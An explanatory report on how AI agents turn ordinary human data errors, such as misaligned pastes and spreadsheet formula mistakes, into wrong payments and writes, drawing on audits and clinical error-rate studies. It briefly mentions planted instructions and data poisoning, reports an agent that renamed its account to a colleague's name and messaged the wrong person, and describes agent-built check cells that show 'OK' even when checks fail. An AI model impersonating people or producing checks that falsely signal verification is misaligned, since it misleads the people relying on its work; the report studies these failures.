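# How AI agents turn honest data errors into wrong actions

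## From a wrong cell to a wrong action

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools to look things up and change things. A chatbot stops once it has produced an answer, but an agent with a goal such as "pay this month's suppliers" opens files, queries databases, sends messages and moves money until the task is finished. Its *upstream data* is the files, records and tool results that it relies on but did not create. People entered much of this data by hand and made some mistakes. When an agent acts on a wrong entry, an ordinary mistake turns into a payment, an order or a deleted record.

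An attacker can hide instructions in a document that an agent will read, or poison the data a model relies on. NIST, the US standards agency, mentions both dangers in its call for evidence, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* (January 2026). A *non-adversarial error* is a mistake nobody planted, such as a typo, a shifted row, a stale copy or a wrong formula, and it contains no hidden command for a security filter to catch.

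### How an agent reads and writes

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and keeps track of state. The model produces a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as a request to read rows 2 to 60 of a sheet. The harness runs the request and adds the result to the model's input as text, and the model produces its next request from that updated input. The agent therefore sees only the parts of a workbook that its requests return. If it requests only two columns, it won't see the note "check with Anna first" in the third.

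Some tool calls only read data, while others, called *writes*, change something outside the agent, such as a bank balance or a database entry. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting models to tools, describes four labels that a tool's supplier can attach to it. They cover whether the tool changes anything, whether its changes can destroy something or only add, whether repeating an identical call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside parties. The standard treats an unlabeled tool as the worst case on all four. A program can use the labels to decide when to ask a person for confirmation. But the labels describe only the tool, so a correctly labeled payment tool will still pay a wrong amount if given one.

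When an agent displays a wrong answer, a reader may notice that the total looks odd and check the file. When the agent writes to a system instead, nobody reviews the result, or someone does so only afterwards. Kraishan (2026) writes in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that the mistakes of a model that calls tools "no longer stay on the page". Wang and colleagues give an example from a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and waited for 81 turns. The two actions that mattered, out of 98, were the rename and the misdirected message, the only ones that changed anything outside the agent. Resetting the agent to an earlier point would not have restored the account name.

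Payments are also harder to retry safely when an agent makes them. Conventional software attaches a key to each request so that the receiving system can discard duplicates. An agent writes a new request each time, and the new request may not match the old key.

Some AI agents already pay real suppliers. Grant (2026) reports a trial in which an agent from LianLian, using Visa's tools, compared suppliers, placed an order and paid for it within set spending and approval limits. In October 2026, BILL, Visa and Billtrust announced a live pilot in which agents make approved invoice payments through suppliers' own portals (Bramwell, 2026, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*). Other products, such as Microsoft's Payables Agent, leave the last step to a person. Microsoft's agent drafts purchase invoices from the ones that arrive by email, and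 someone has to approve each draft before it posts.

### A payment run

Suppose a firm keeps a workbook of what it owes. Column A has the supplier names, which rarely change. Column B has the amounts, which a clerk pastes in every Friday from the accounts system. One Friday the accounts system lists one supplier a row lower than the workbook does. The clerk pastes the amounts without noticing, and two suppliers end up with each other's figures.

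| Supplier | Owed, going by the invoices ($) | Amount in the workbook ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Alder Freight | 12,400 | 12,400 |
| Birch Paper | 3,150 | 31,900 |
| Cedar Tools | 31,900 | 3,150 |
| Dunmore Print | 8,760 | 8,760 |
| Total | 56,210 | 56,210 |

On Monday the firm's agent opens the workbook, reads four rows and releases four payments. Birch Paper gets $28,750 too much and Cedar Tools $28,750 too little. Every cell that should contain a number did, and the column total is correct. A test for absurd values would probably miss the error, because both wrong amounts are sums the firm owes to somebody. The agent followed its instructions. To discover the mistake, it would have needed an invoice, last month's payments or other information from outside those two columns.

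### Fault, error and failure

Researchers who study agents have borrowed engineers' terms for the stages of this process from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A *failure* is the event in which a service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of the error. In the payment run, the misaligned paste is the fault, the two wrong amounts in column B are the error, and the failure happens on Monday when the money leaves. The error was there all weekend, and if the clerk had pasted a new, properly aligned list on Sunday night, there would have been no failure. *Basic Concepts* points out that many errors never cause a failure, because something overwrites them or nobody needs the part of the system they are in.

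The labels depend on where we draw the boundary of the system. If we treat the workbook as a separate service that supplies amounts, it has already failed by the time the agent reads it. That failure is an external fault for the agent, and it becomes an error in the agent's working state. The bank then receives a valid instruction to pay the wrong sum.

For an agent, it matters a great deal whether an error comes with a warning. A *loud error* does, such as a timeout, a refused request or a missing file. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool should put its error flag inside the result it returns because, according to a comment in the protocol's code library for the Go programming language, the model could not otherwise see the problem and correct its course. A *silent error* is a wrong value that arrives in the expected format with no error message. *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents,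 uses almost the same definition. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the tool collection ToolUniverse, uses a broader one that includes incomplete or ambiguous information, as long as the call looks successful and nobody adequately discloses the limitation. In the engineering literature, Avižienis and colleagues would call the Birch Paper figure an "unsignaled" failure, because they reserve "silent failure" for a system that produces no output at all.

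Agents react differently to the two kinds. Kraishan found that they treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, but also raised problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. On Monday, the payment agent did what *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) calls *silent ingestion*, accepting faulty data on first contact, before any retry and without detecting the problem. If the error had been explicit, the agent would have stopped. The suppliers would have waited a day and the clerk would have been inconvenienced, but someone could have sorted the problem out later.

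### Where the flaw can lie

An agent can pay Birch Paper $31,900 for three quite different reasons, and its log may look much the same in each case.

In the payment run, the firm's own workbook contains the wrong figure, and the agent fetched that figure accurately. Software can confirm that a file is exactly as the clerk saved it, but as Wang and colleagues observe, an intact item can still be wrong.

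The workbook can also be right while the agent receives a bad copy, such as last week's version from a cache, the first fifty of sixty rows, or a table whose labels shifted in transit. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) introduces ToxicBench, a benchmark built around this case. In its opening example, an agent has to name the store with the highest revenue. The table lists Store B at $450,000, but a program between the tool and the agent changes the label, so the agent receives Store A at $450,000 with no warning. This closely resembles the payment run, except that the original table stays correct and the agent can check it.

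An agent's copy of the data can also be wrong when nobody has deliberately altered it. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent requests containing plausible mistakes to the APIs (the interfaces through which programs make requests) of 15 public research databases. Eleven accepted at least one mistake without returning an error. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with a success code. In the worst case, that count was 691 times too large. Six of the 14 that could be tested with an oversized page request returned fewer records than requested, also without an error. An agent that mistakes such a page for the whole list has only a partial copy.

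In the last case, the value is right both in the source and on arrival, but the agent misreads its label, unit or meaning. The agent might take the $31,900 beside Birch Paper for the amount due when it is a year's spending, or a credit that Birch Paper owes the firm. ToxicBench includes errors of this kind, such as swapped column meanings and outdated data dictionaries (the lists that explain what each column contains). Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs, and in 10 of them the trouble began at the stage where an agent interprets a result and updates its state. This category overlaps with bad copies, since an outdated dictionary is a stale copy of one file that leads the agent to misread another.

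Whether rereading helps depends on which of these errors occurred. If the source is wrong, rereading it returns the same wrong value, and ten matching readings may look like confirmation even though the repeats add no evidence. If the copy is bad, the outcome depends on whether the fault repeats. ToxicBench's main setting corrupts only the first eligible result, so a plain retry can return clean data. In Dip and colleagues' benchmark, the fault recurs on every call, so a retry returns the same wrong count. An agent that has misunderstood a heading will fetch the correct number again and probably misunderstand it again.

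Automatic consistency tests have the same limit. Dip and colleagues test a filtered count by adding the records that meet a condition to the records that don't, and comparing the sum with the count for both together. An ignored filter makes the two totals differ. But if somebody had entered the wrong species for half the records in the database, the totals would still match, because wrong records add up the same way right ones do. *Reconciliation*, the comparison of a figure with an independent record of the same thing, would expose a wrong source. For Birch Paper, that record is the invoice.

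Recovery rates in the experiments on agents are probably higher than they would be for an agent whose source is wrong, because the experiments leave the agent a way to get correct data. Tao and Yin deliberately keep their source tables correct, so that a wrong answer can't come from faithfully analysing a bad table. They also confirmed that a script could recover the right answer from the raw data in all 119 tasks where the corruption unambiguously changed the conclusion. Kraishan's faults occur once per trial, and later calls behave normally. The agent with the misaligned workbook can't get the correct data unless somebody kept another record and gave the agent access to it.

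### The argument to be tested

Agents read the same files that people do, and researchers have spent decades counting the mistakes in those files. These counts should help predict how often agents will make wrong writes. Collecting them requires no experiments on agents, because the mistakes were in the files before any agent opened them.

A wrong cell leads to a wrong payment only after several further steps, and any of them could make the prediction fail. The wrong cell has to be a *critical cell*, one that can change the agent's current answer or action; a mistake in a column the agent never uses has no effect. The agent then has to miss the error, and every check between the agent and the bank has to fail to catch it. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and they measure a system's trust in another system by its lack of means to cope with the other's failures.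 By that measure, an agent that has only the workbook to rely on trusts it completely, however cautious its prompt is.

The researchers may also have left out relevant cells. The usual measure is the *cell error rate*, the share of a spreadsheet's cells that are wrong, and most studies calculate it only for formula cells. The figure beside Birch Paper is a pasted number, so most studies would leave it out. An audit of a workbook also doesn't cover stale copies and misread units, which add to any errors in the file.

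People can also correct a workbook as they read it. A clerk who has sent Birch Paper about $3,000 a month for years would probably stop at $31,900, call someone, and correct the cell without telling anybody else. If that happens often, a firm can have a fairly high rate of wrong cells and still make few wrong payments. An agent that takes over the clerk's reading may not make these corrections, and if it doesn't, the same files could lead to more wrong payments than they did when people handled them.

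## How often spreadsheets and records are wrong

Researchers have measured spreadsheet errors through laboratory experiments and audits since the 1980s. In an experiment, participants build a spreadsheet to solve a word problem, and researchers check it against a known solution. In an audit, an inspector checks a spreadsheet that an organisation already uses, without knowing how many errors it contains. Either method can produce a cell error rate, which normally counts only the cells where a mistake originates, not cells that are wrong only because they depend on those cells.

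Laboratory researchers know the right answer, so they can find every error, but the error rates they report depend heavily on the task and on what they count. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists experiments with rates from 1.0% to 21%. The 21% comes from a study that counted mistakes before participants had a chance to correct them, and the 1.0% from people working in groups of three. On a deliberately simple problem about building two walls, undergraduates got 2.2% of cells wrong and business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet development got 1.1% wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most spreadsheets in these experiments had only 25 to 50 cells, yet 51% of them contained an error.

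*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that an average of 3.9% of cells were wrong across 14 laboratory studies, in which 967 people worked alone. Programmers have a similar error rate, with 1.9% to 3.7% of lines wrong in four large collections of code inspections.

A working file has usually had more than one author and been used many times, so someone may have corrected its early mistakes, but use can also add new ones. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) describes an experiment by Teo and Tan in which 70 people built a spreadsheet and later changed some of its inputs. Only 13 of them then corrected any errors, and the total number of errors rose. The laboratory average may therefore be a poor guide to finished files, and audits are better evidence.

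### Audits of working files

Panko also compiles intensive inspections of 85 working spreadsheets, most done by commercial auditing firms that spent several days on each file. The inspectors found errors in 94% of the files. Only two of the compiled studies give a cell error rate. Together they cover three spreadsheets, with rates of 1.2%, 2.2% and 2.5%.

*An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reports a larger audit, run by a team at Dartmouth College's business school, that used one procedure throughout. The team trained students and recent graduates for about ten hours each and gave them two auditing programs and an eleven-step protocol. These auditors checked 50 finished spreadsheets from companies, a college, a state agency and the web, spending an average of 3.25 hours on each, and found errors in 47. They found 483 separate mistakes. Because people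 copy formulas across rows and columns, these produced 4,855 wrong cells, or 1.79% of the 270,722 formulas in the sample.

The largest category was hard-coding, which means typing a number into a formula that should refer to another cell. A formula that multiplies sales by 1.05 instead of referring to the growth rate's cell gives the right answer until the growth rate changes. Hard-coding accounts for 2,111 of the 4,855 wrong cells, and without it the error rate falls to about 1.0%. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2007) gives a range of 0.8% to 1.8% for these 50 files, depending on the definition of an error. The auditors probably missed some errors, because they couldn't consult the people who built the files and didn't count a suspicious formula unless they were sure it was wrong.

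In their next study, Powell and colleagues audited 25 spreadsheets, five from each of five organisations and each from a different developer. Two researchers audited each spreadsheet independently, pooled their findings and went through them with the developer, who could explain what each formula was meant to do. The researchers raised 381 issues, of which 117 turned out to be errors. (The paper gives 177 at one point, but its table adds up to 117.) Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no errors.

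Correcting 47 of the 117 errors changed no numbers, often because the formula pointed to a wrong cell that happened to contain the right number. The other 70 errors did affect a number. The researchers could calculate a percentage change for 66 of them, and it was below 10% in 47 cases and above 100% in four. The largest error came to more than $100 million. Two files from one organisation contained 66 of the 117 errors, while the five files from a small consulting firm had none. Going by the results for each file, only 11 of the 25 spreadsheets had an error that affected any number.

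| Count | Files | Share with an error | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panko's compilation | 85 | 94% | Each auditor's own definition |
| Powell and colleagues, 50-file audit | 50 | 94% | Mainly wrong formulas and hard-coded numbers |
| Powell and colleagues, 25-file audit | 25 | 64% | Errors confirmed with the developer |
| The same 25 files | 25 | 44% | Confirmed errors that changed a number |

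### Does 94% mean that nearly every spreadsheet misleads?

The notes to Panko's table from 2000 suggest that the auditors were counting substantial errors. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand counted a spreadsheet as wrong only if it was off by at least 5%. KPMG counted "major errors", and Butler, who audited spreadsheets for the UK tax authority, reported only errors large enough to require more tax. Those three sources supplied 52 of the 85 files.

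The weakest part of the compilation is a set of 30 project-finance models reviewed by Lawrence and Lee, all of which are counted as having errors. Powell and colleagues point out that Lawrence and Lee reviewed first versions, which the developers then revised six times on average, and that they recorded "issues" with 6.9% of the distinct formulas. Issues are not always errors, and in the 25-file audit fewer than a third of the issues turned out to be errors.

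Dropping those 30 models lowers the share of files with errors only slightly, from 94% to 91%. The average cell error rate falls much further, from 5.2% across the 43 spreadsheets in an earlier version of Panko's compilation to about 1.3% across the remaining 13. Powell and colleagues also object that three of that version's seven sources are unpublished and that most don't explain what they counted or how they searched. They conclude that the evidence can't support a reliable estimate, but add that no study of actual spreadsheets has found errors to be rare.

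Most of the gap between 94% and 44% probably comes from the choice of files. Firms pay for several days of auditing when a model is large and a lot of money depends on it, and a large model is more likely to contain at least one error. The project-finance models averaged 2,182 distinct formulas. Powell's volunteers chose their own files and were asked for one that the developer understood well. Neither sample was drawn at random from a company's files. Error rates can vary widely even within one firm. Clermont and colleagues, whose work the same review describes, audited three large workbooks and found cell error rates of 0.08%, 1.3% and 6.7%. Only 241 of the 1,832 faulty cells they identified were quantitative errors, which produce a wrong number.

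So 94% is believable as the share of large, important models that contain at least one error, but it is not the share of all spreadsheets that mislead their readers. An agent's owner also needs a rate per cell, because only the cells that the agent uses can lead to a wrong action. For formulas in finished files, a rate of 1% to 2% per cell seems the fairest reading of the audits. Errors are not spread evenly across files, however. One workbook in the 50-file audit contained 1,711 of the 4,855 wrong cells, so an agent could work through many nearly clean files and then open one with hundreds of errors.

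Other writers often repeat the 94% figure without any of this context. In their literature review *Spreadsheet quality assurance*, Poon, Lau and colleagues (2023) write that about 94% of spreadsheets in use contained faults. They cite a 2009 article by McDaid and Rust on test-driven development and a 2007 paper by Panko on overconfidence. The figure almost certainly goes back to Panko's compilation. In 2000, its recent audits covered 54 files, 91% of them with errors, and *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) gives the same numbers. Adding the 30 project-finance models raised the share to 94%. For this figure, a review of research up to 2022 therefore relies on fewer than a hundred files audited around the turn of the century, and the increase from 91% to 94% comes from issues in first drafts.

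### Values that people typed in

These rates describe formulas, but the agent in the payment run read a number that a clerk had pasted. The auditors of the 50 files also looked for wrong inputs, but these made up only six of the 483 mistakes they found, although the median file contained 562 typed numbers. That count is a poor measure of how often typed numbers are wrong, because a wrong invoice amount looks like any other amount, whereas an inspector can see that a SUM formula stops one row short. Powell and colleagues write that the data in most spreadsheets is undocumented and that there is "no practical way to check it", and they think even the original developer would struggle.

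Panko notes that people rarely mistype numbers in laboratory studies. But participants in those studies copy only a few figures from a short problem, which is easier than keeping a supplier list up to date for years. By contrast, when Caulkins and colleagues interviewed 45 managers about the spreadsheet errors they had seen, the managers mentioned inaccurate data most often, according to Powell and colleagues.

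Public failures also suggest that errors in typed and pasted values matter. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, classified 121 incidents from the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group's archive. They attribute 35 to formulas and logic, 19 to data entry, and 17 to data handling, such as pasting, sorting and moving data between systems. In one data-entry case, a mistyped date cost Norway's sovereign wealth fund about $92 million. Sutter County in California received about $105 million in state education money instead of $25 million because a row had shifted in the Excel file used to distribute the funds. The error was corrected only because the county noticed the windfall and returned it.

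The archive can't provide an error rate, because it contains mostly severe cases that reached the press and nobody knows the total number of spreadsheets they were drawn from. Researchers also classify the causes differently. In 2008 Powell and colleagues thought perhaps 80% of the archive's reports concerned formulas, while Thorne and Collins classified only two of the 16 incidents from before 2010 that way.

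Clinical research has better data on error rates because trial staff routinely compare database entries with the original records. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, identified 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008 and pooled their results after removing outliers. They calculated error rates by dividing the number of wrong values by the number of values inspected.

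| How the value reached the database | Wrong values | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A person found it in a medical record (abstraction) | 6.57% | 5.51–7.72% |
| Software scanned a paper form | 0.74% | 0.21–1.60% |
| One person typed it from a structured form | 0.29% | 0.24–0.35% |
| Two people typed it separately and a third settled differences | 0.14% | 0.08–0.20% |

Typing from a form is mostly copying. Abstraction is harder because the person has to search a patient's notes and decide which of several values belongs in a field. Office work includes both. A clerk who copies the total from a standard invoice is doing something close to single entry, while one who reads a contract and three emails to work out what a supplier is owed is abstracting.

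A clerk who enters 200 amounts a week would get roughly one wrong every two weeks at the single-entry rate, and about 13 wrong every week at the abstraction rate. The abstraction rate is probably too high for ordinary invoices, which are tidier than medical records. Abstraction rates in individual papers ranged from 0.7% to almost 28%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office. Neither rate accounts well for misaligned pastes, because a single one can make a whole column wrong.

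The pooled rates have other weaknesses. Garza and colleagues warn that differences in counting rules can change a rate by a factor of two or more, and that teams with low error rates are more likely to publish them. Most of the papers also predate the web-based forms that trials now use. *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* (Nahm, Pieper and Cunningham, 2008) reports 14.3 errors per 10,000 fields (about 0.14%) from source to database in trials with electronic data capture. This suggests that a well-run process can have a far lower error rate than the abstraction average.

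Error rates for business records are harder to find. Taktile (2026), a software vendor, reports that human underwriters matched the expected value in around 89% of fields when they transferred figures from financial statements into a lender's standard layout. The other 11% include cases where underwriters applied an ambiguous guideline inconsistently or ignored a note in the statements, so they are not all typing errors. The figure also comes from a vendor that was testing agents for the same job. Still, the task is a business version of abstraction, and its error rate is also much higher than that of plain typing.

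### Workbooks that agents build

Agents now produce some of the files that people and other agents will later read. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) introduce MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial workbook from scratch using the inputs and instructions it is given. They tested more than 20 agents, made from eight models in up to four kinds of harness. The best passed 16% of the tasks.

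A workbook can have every number right and still fail for reasons such as dates that are hard to change, so that 16% doesn't measure accuracy. A more useful measure for wrong data is whether the agent answered all of a task's questions correctly. The best agent did so on 59% of the tasks rated Medium or harder, and on 45% of the Hard ones. One wrong answer fails a task, and one task has 130 questions, so a failed workbook may be mostly right. The 41% of Medium-or-harder tasks it failed is therefore comparable to the share of spreadsheets with at least one error, not to a cell error rate. Poeltl and colleagues report no human baseline, and the longest task would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours, so we can't tell from these results whether people would make fewer mistakes.

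Another benchmark, Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark*, now archived, lists accuracies of 76.67% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 75.94% for Claude Opus 5.5. The top 14 models scored within six percentage points of one another. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the higher scores here don't show that agents have improved.

Poeltl and colleagues attribute 44% of the agents' numerically wrong attempts to misread instructions, as when an agent paid a full monthly salary twice a month. A further 28% came from poor professional judgment, such as comparing a profit figure that included other income with a budget that excluded it. Another 11% were mistakes in carrying out a correctly understood task, such as modelling 45 loan payments instead of 46. Most of the rest were technical failures, including blank answer cells. Among the agents that used Claude and GPT models, misreading and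 poor judgment accounted for 85% of the wrong attempts. By comparison, in one of the human experiments that Panko describes, 23% of errors were mechanical slips such as typing mistakes or pointing to the wrong cell. The stronger agents seem to make fewer such slips, but a misread instruction may be harder to spot when a workbook applies it consistently, because all the formulas agree with one another.

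The agents often added checks to their workbooks, but many of these checks could not have caught a real error. One agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years and then tested whether the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does. Another built a summary cell that displayed "OK" unless a check displayed "FAIL", so it still displayed "OK" when a check broke and returned an Excel error code. Poeltl and colleagues found summary cells with this kind of fault in dozens of workbooks from several agents. An agent that later relied on one of these cells would assume the numbers had been checked.

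## How one wrong cell spreads and when it does harm

When 1% or 2% of the cells in a spreadsheet contain errors, the figures that people and agents act on can be wrong far more often than that. Such a figure often depends on many other cells, and a mistake in any of them can make it wrong.

Suppose a share *e* of cells is wrong. One cell is then right with probability 1 − *e*. If a mistake in one cell makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, *n* cells are all right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The probability of a *bottom-line error*, a wrong value in a result that someone uses, is therefore

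P = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 1%, a result that depends on 25 cells has a 22% chance of being wrong, and a result that depends on 100 cells has a 63% chance. At the laboratory average of 3.9%, the chances are 63% and 98%. The 63% appears twice because P depends almost entirely on *n* × *e*, the expected number of mistakes, which is about one for both 100 cells at 1% and 25 cells at 3.9%. When the expected number is one, about 37% of calculations contain no mistakes and the other 63% contain at least one.

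Panko uses this arithmetic to argue that a large spreadsheet very probably contains at least one wrong result. The 100 cells don't have to form a single chain, though. If they form 25 separate chains of four cells each, the chance that at least one result in the workbook is wrong is still 63%, but each result depends on only four cells and has a 4% chance of being wrong. The 63% risk applies to an auditor who signs off the whole workbook, while an agent that takes one figure from it faces a 4% risk.

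### How many cells lie behind a figure

The best evidence on the size of real calculations comes from Enron, the US energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. Its employees' emails became public during the legal investigation, and Hermans and Murphy-Hill extracted 15,770 readable spreadsheets from the attachments (*Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails*, 2014). The 9,120 files with formulas average 2,223 formulas each, or 100 if copies of the same formula count only once. Panko cites these spreadsheets as evidence that calculations with 100 or more cells are plausible.

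A few enormous files pull these averages up. *Enron versus EUSES* (Jansen, 2015) reports much smaller medians of 128 formulas and 14 distinct formulas per file. The median formula drew, directly or indirectly, on three other cells. A quarter of formulas drew on 18 or more, and one drew on 22,702.

At a 1% error rate, there is a 4% chance of a mistake somewhere in the median formula and the three cells behind it. With 18 cells behind a formula, the chance is 17%. Totals and amounts due tend to come at the end of a calculation, so they probably depend on more cells than the median formula does. Hermans and Murphy-Hill found a calculation chain of five or more steps in 22% of the files with formulas, and the longest chain had 1,205 steps.

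The number of upstream cells can also exaggerate the risk. The Enron formula with the most direct references, 13,057, looks up one item in a table of 256 columns and 51 rows and returns the value from the third column. Nearly all of those cells could be wrong without affecting the answer. So *n* should be the number of cells whose values affect the result, which nobody has measured for a large collection of files.

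### Copied formulas

The formula for P also assumes that mistakes are independent. In spreadsheets they often aren't, because people write a formula once and copy it down a column, so a mistake in it appears in every row.

In *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context*, Clermont, Hanin and Mittermeir (2008) measured this effect in the accounting department of an international company. Their software grouped identical formulas so that an auditor could spot cells that broke a pattern, and the auditor confirmed each error with the person who had built the sheet. The three workbooks contained 36,429 formulas, but only 1,859 distinct ones. The auditor found 109 mistakes, which copying had multiplied into 1,832 wrong cells, or about 17 per mistake. In the worst category, people had typed a number where a formula belonged, and 16 such mistakes accounted for 1,222 of the wrong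 cells.

These results provide a rough test of whether the errors were independent. The workbooks had 78 sheets with an average of 467 formulas each, and the number of wrong cells was about 5% of the number of formulas. If each formula had carried its own separate 5% risk, practically every sheet would have contained an error, but 38% had none.

Counting each distinct formula once gives a better estimate. At a 1% error rate, the median Enron file has a 72% chance of at least one mistake if we count all 128 formulas, but only 13% if we count the 14 distinct ones. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, although copying can also introduce mistakes. Clermont and colleagues found 24 cases where someone had copied a formula too far, which produced 215 wrong cells.

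Errors also cluster by file, as they did in the 50-file audit. Of the 1,832 wrong cells in the industrial audit, 1,561 were in one workbook, which was still under construction. Clustering lowers the share of files with an error even if the average error rate stays the same. For example, if every file has a 100-cell calculation and each cell has a 1% chance of being wrong, 63% of files have a bottom-line error. If instead nine files in ten have an error rate of 0.1% and the tenth has 9.1%, the average is still 1%, but only 19% of files have a bottom-line error.

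### One exchange rate, forty prices

A typed value can spread as far as a copied formula. Suppose a retailer's workbook converts forty European list prices into dollars using an exchange rate stored in a single cell. The rate should be 1.08 dollars per euro, but someone types 1.18.

| Product | List price (€) | Correct price ($) | Price in the workbook ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp | 50 | 54.00 | 59.00 |
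| Office chair | 120 | 129.60 | 141.60 |
| Standing desk | 310 | 334.80 | 365.80 |
| 37 other products | … | … | 9.3% too high |

An agent that updates the retailer's online shop from this list will enter forty wrong prices because of one wrong digit. It can't detect the error by comparing the prices with one another, because they have all risen by the same proportion.

Now suppose a clerk types all forty dollar prices by hand, with a 1% chance of getting each one wrong. The list has a 33% chance of containing an error, but it will rarely contain more than two. With the shared exchange rate, there is a 1% chance that the clerk mistypes the rate and all forty prices are wrong. Both methods produce 0.4 wrong prices per list on average, so a firm can't tell from the average alone how many prices could be wrong at once.

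The shared cell is at least easy to repair, since correcting the rate corrects all forty prices. But Clermont and colleagues point out that a copied formula keeps no record of where it came from, so correcting it in one row leaves the others wrong.

Enron's files contain examples of both kinds of mistake. In *Finding Errors in the Enron Spreadsheet Corpus*, Schmitz and Jannach (2016) looked for pairs of files in which the later version corrected the earlier one, and identified 28 errors that produced wrong numbers. In one file, a formula multiplied the wrong cell by 1,500, and the result was too low until a colleague noticed. In another, someone forgot to multiply by the gas price, and the omission appeared in six copied formulas. The method finds only errors that somebody at Enron already caught, so it can't show how many remained.

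Hermans and Murphy-Hill also measured how many formulas depend on a faulty cell, using the error codes that Excel displays when, for example, a formula divides by zero. They found such codes in 24% of the files with formulas. Of the distinct formulas that displayed a code, 59% fed at least one other formula, and on average 9.6 other formulas depended on a faulty cell. This is an imperfect measure of how far a mistake spreads, since a cell may display a code only because it inherited one from another cell. Inheritance also makes these errors easy to notice, because a total with a broken input normally displays the code too. A wrong number spreads through the same references, but no code marks it as an error.

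Mistakes also spread between files. In Jansen's analysis, 11% of the Enron spreadsheets linked to another spreadsheet. Email was a much more common route. Enron's staff sent about 100 emails a day with a spreadsheet attached, and the archive contains 51,572 Excel attachments but only 16,189 different files, an average of about three copies each. When somebody corrects a workbook, the copies in other people's inboxes stay wrong. An agent that searches a mailbox for last month's prices could easily open an uncorrected copy, and may then save the wrong price in its notes for later steps.

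### Errors that change nothing, for now

Many mistakes don't change the result, though the calculation so far treats them all as if they do. In the 25-file audit by Powell and colleagues, 70 of 117 confirmed errors affected a number, and in the industrial audit, only 24 of 109 did. If a share *q* of mistakes has an effect, *q* × *e* should replace *e* in the formula.

| Cell error rate | Share of errors that change a number | 25 cells | 100 cells |
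|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 100% | 63% | 98% |
| 1% | 100% | 22% | 63% |
| 1% | 60% (Powell and colleagues) | 14% | 45% |
| 1% | 22% (Clermont and colleagues) | 5% | 20% |

The chances in the last row are probably too low. An error rate of 1% already leaves out most of the numbers that people typed into formulas, which seldom cause an immediate problem, so the 22% partly discounts the same harmless errors again. Even so, the table shows that the chance of a wrong result depends heavily on *q*. For a calculation with 100 cells, that chance is more than two-thirds lower in the last row than in the second, although the cell error rate is the same.

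Whether an error matters also depends on which number someone uses. In the payment run, a manager who reads only the column total gets the right answer, while the agent pays the wrong amounts. An error may also have no effect on a decision that depends on a threshold. If a firm requires approval for invoices above $1,000, an agent that reads $900 as $950 will still route the invoice correctly, but it will overpay by $50 if it then pays the invoice.

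Many of the harmless errors are harmless only until the next update. Clermont and colleagues describe how staff at the company carefully checked the values in their workbooks but not the formulas. When a result looked wrong and the cause wasn't obvious, they often typed the correct number over the formula. The sheet was then right only until its inputs changed, as with other hard-coded numbers.

Agents that update files are therefore a particular concern. An agent that enters next month's inputs and relies on the workbook to recalculate everything could turn several old repairs into wrong numbers at once. Reading only this month's total may do no harm.

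### What the public failures have in common

Audits rarely follow an error beyond the spreadsheet. The largest source on the consequences of these errors is an archive of published disasters. Thorne and Collins assigned each of its 121 incidents, which date from 1995 to 2026, to one of twelve categories. They used ChatGPT to suggest initial groupings, then reviewed every case by hand.

| Category | Incidents | Example |
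|---|---|---|
| Formula and logic | 35 | An election count in Putney, London, omitted 6,558 votes from the announced total |
| Data entry | 19 | Norway's sovereign wealth fund used a wrong date |
| Data handling | 17 | TransAlta pasted its bids out of line |
| Hidden or embedded data | 12 | The UK defence ministry exposed about 18,700 Afghan applicants through hidden rows |
| Governance and overdependence | 10 | Credit Suisse relied too heavily on complex trading spreadsheets |
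| Capacity, format and conversion | 6 | Excel turned the names of genes into dates |
| Deliberate manipulation | 6 | A trader at Allfirst hid $691 million in losses |
| Design and usability | 5 | A hard-coded value led a South African pension fund to overpay departing members |
| Unclassified | 5 | No cause identifiable |
| Disclosure and sharing | 3 | A school in Hull sent parents its list of new pupils |
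| Broken links | 2 | A bad link caused a $6 million error |
| Security exploitation | 1 | Attackers used an Excel file to deliver malware |

Formula, data-entry and data-handling mistakes make up 71 of the 121 incidents and occur in every period. They are also the categories most relevant to an agent that acts on wrong values. The incidents involving hidden data, disclosure and poor governance can do serious harm even when every number is right. (Some of the paper's counts don't quite agree. It removes ten cases from a list of 129, for example, and analyses 121.)

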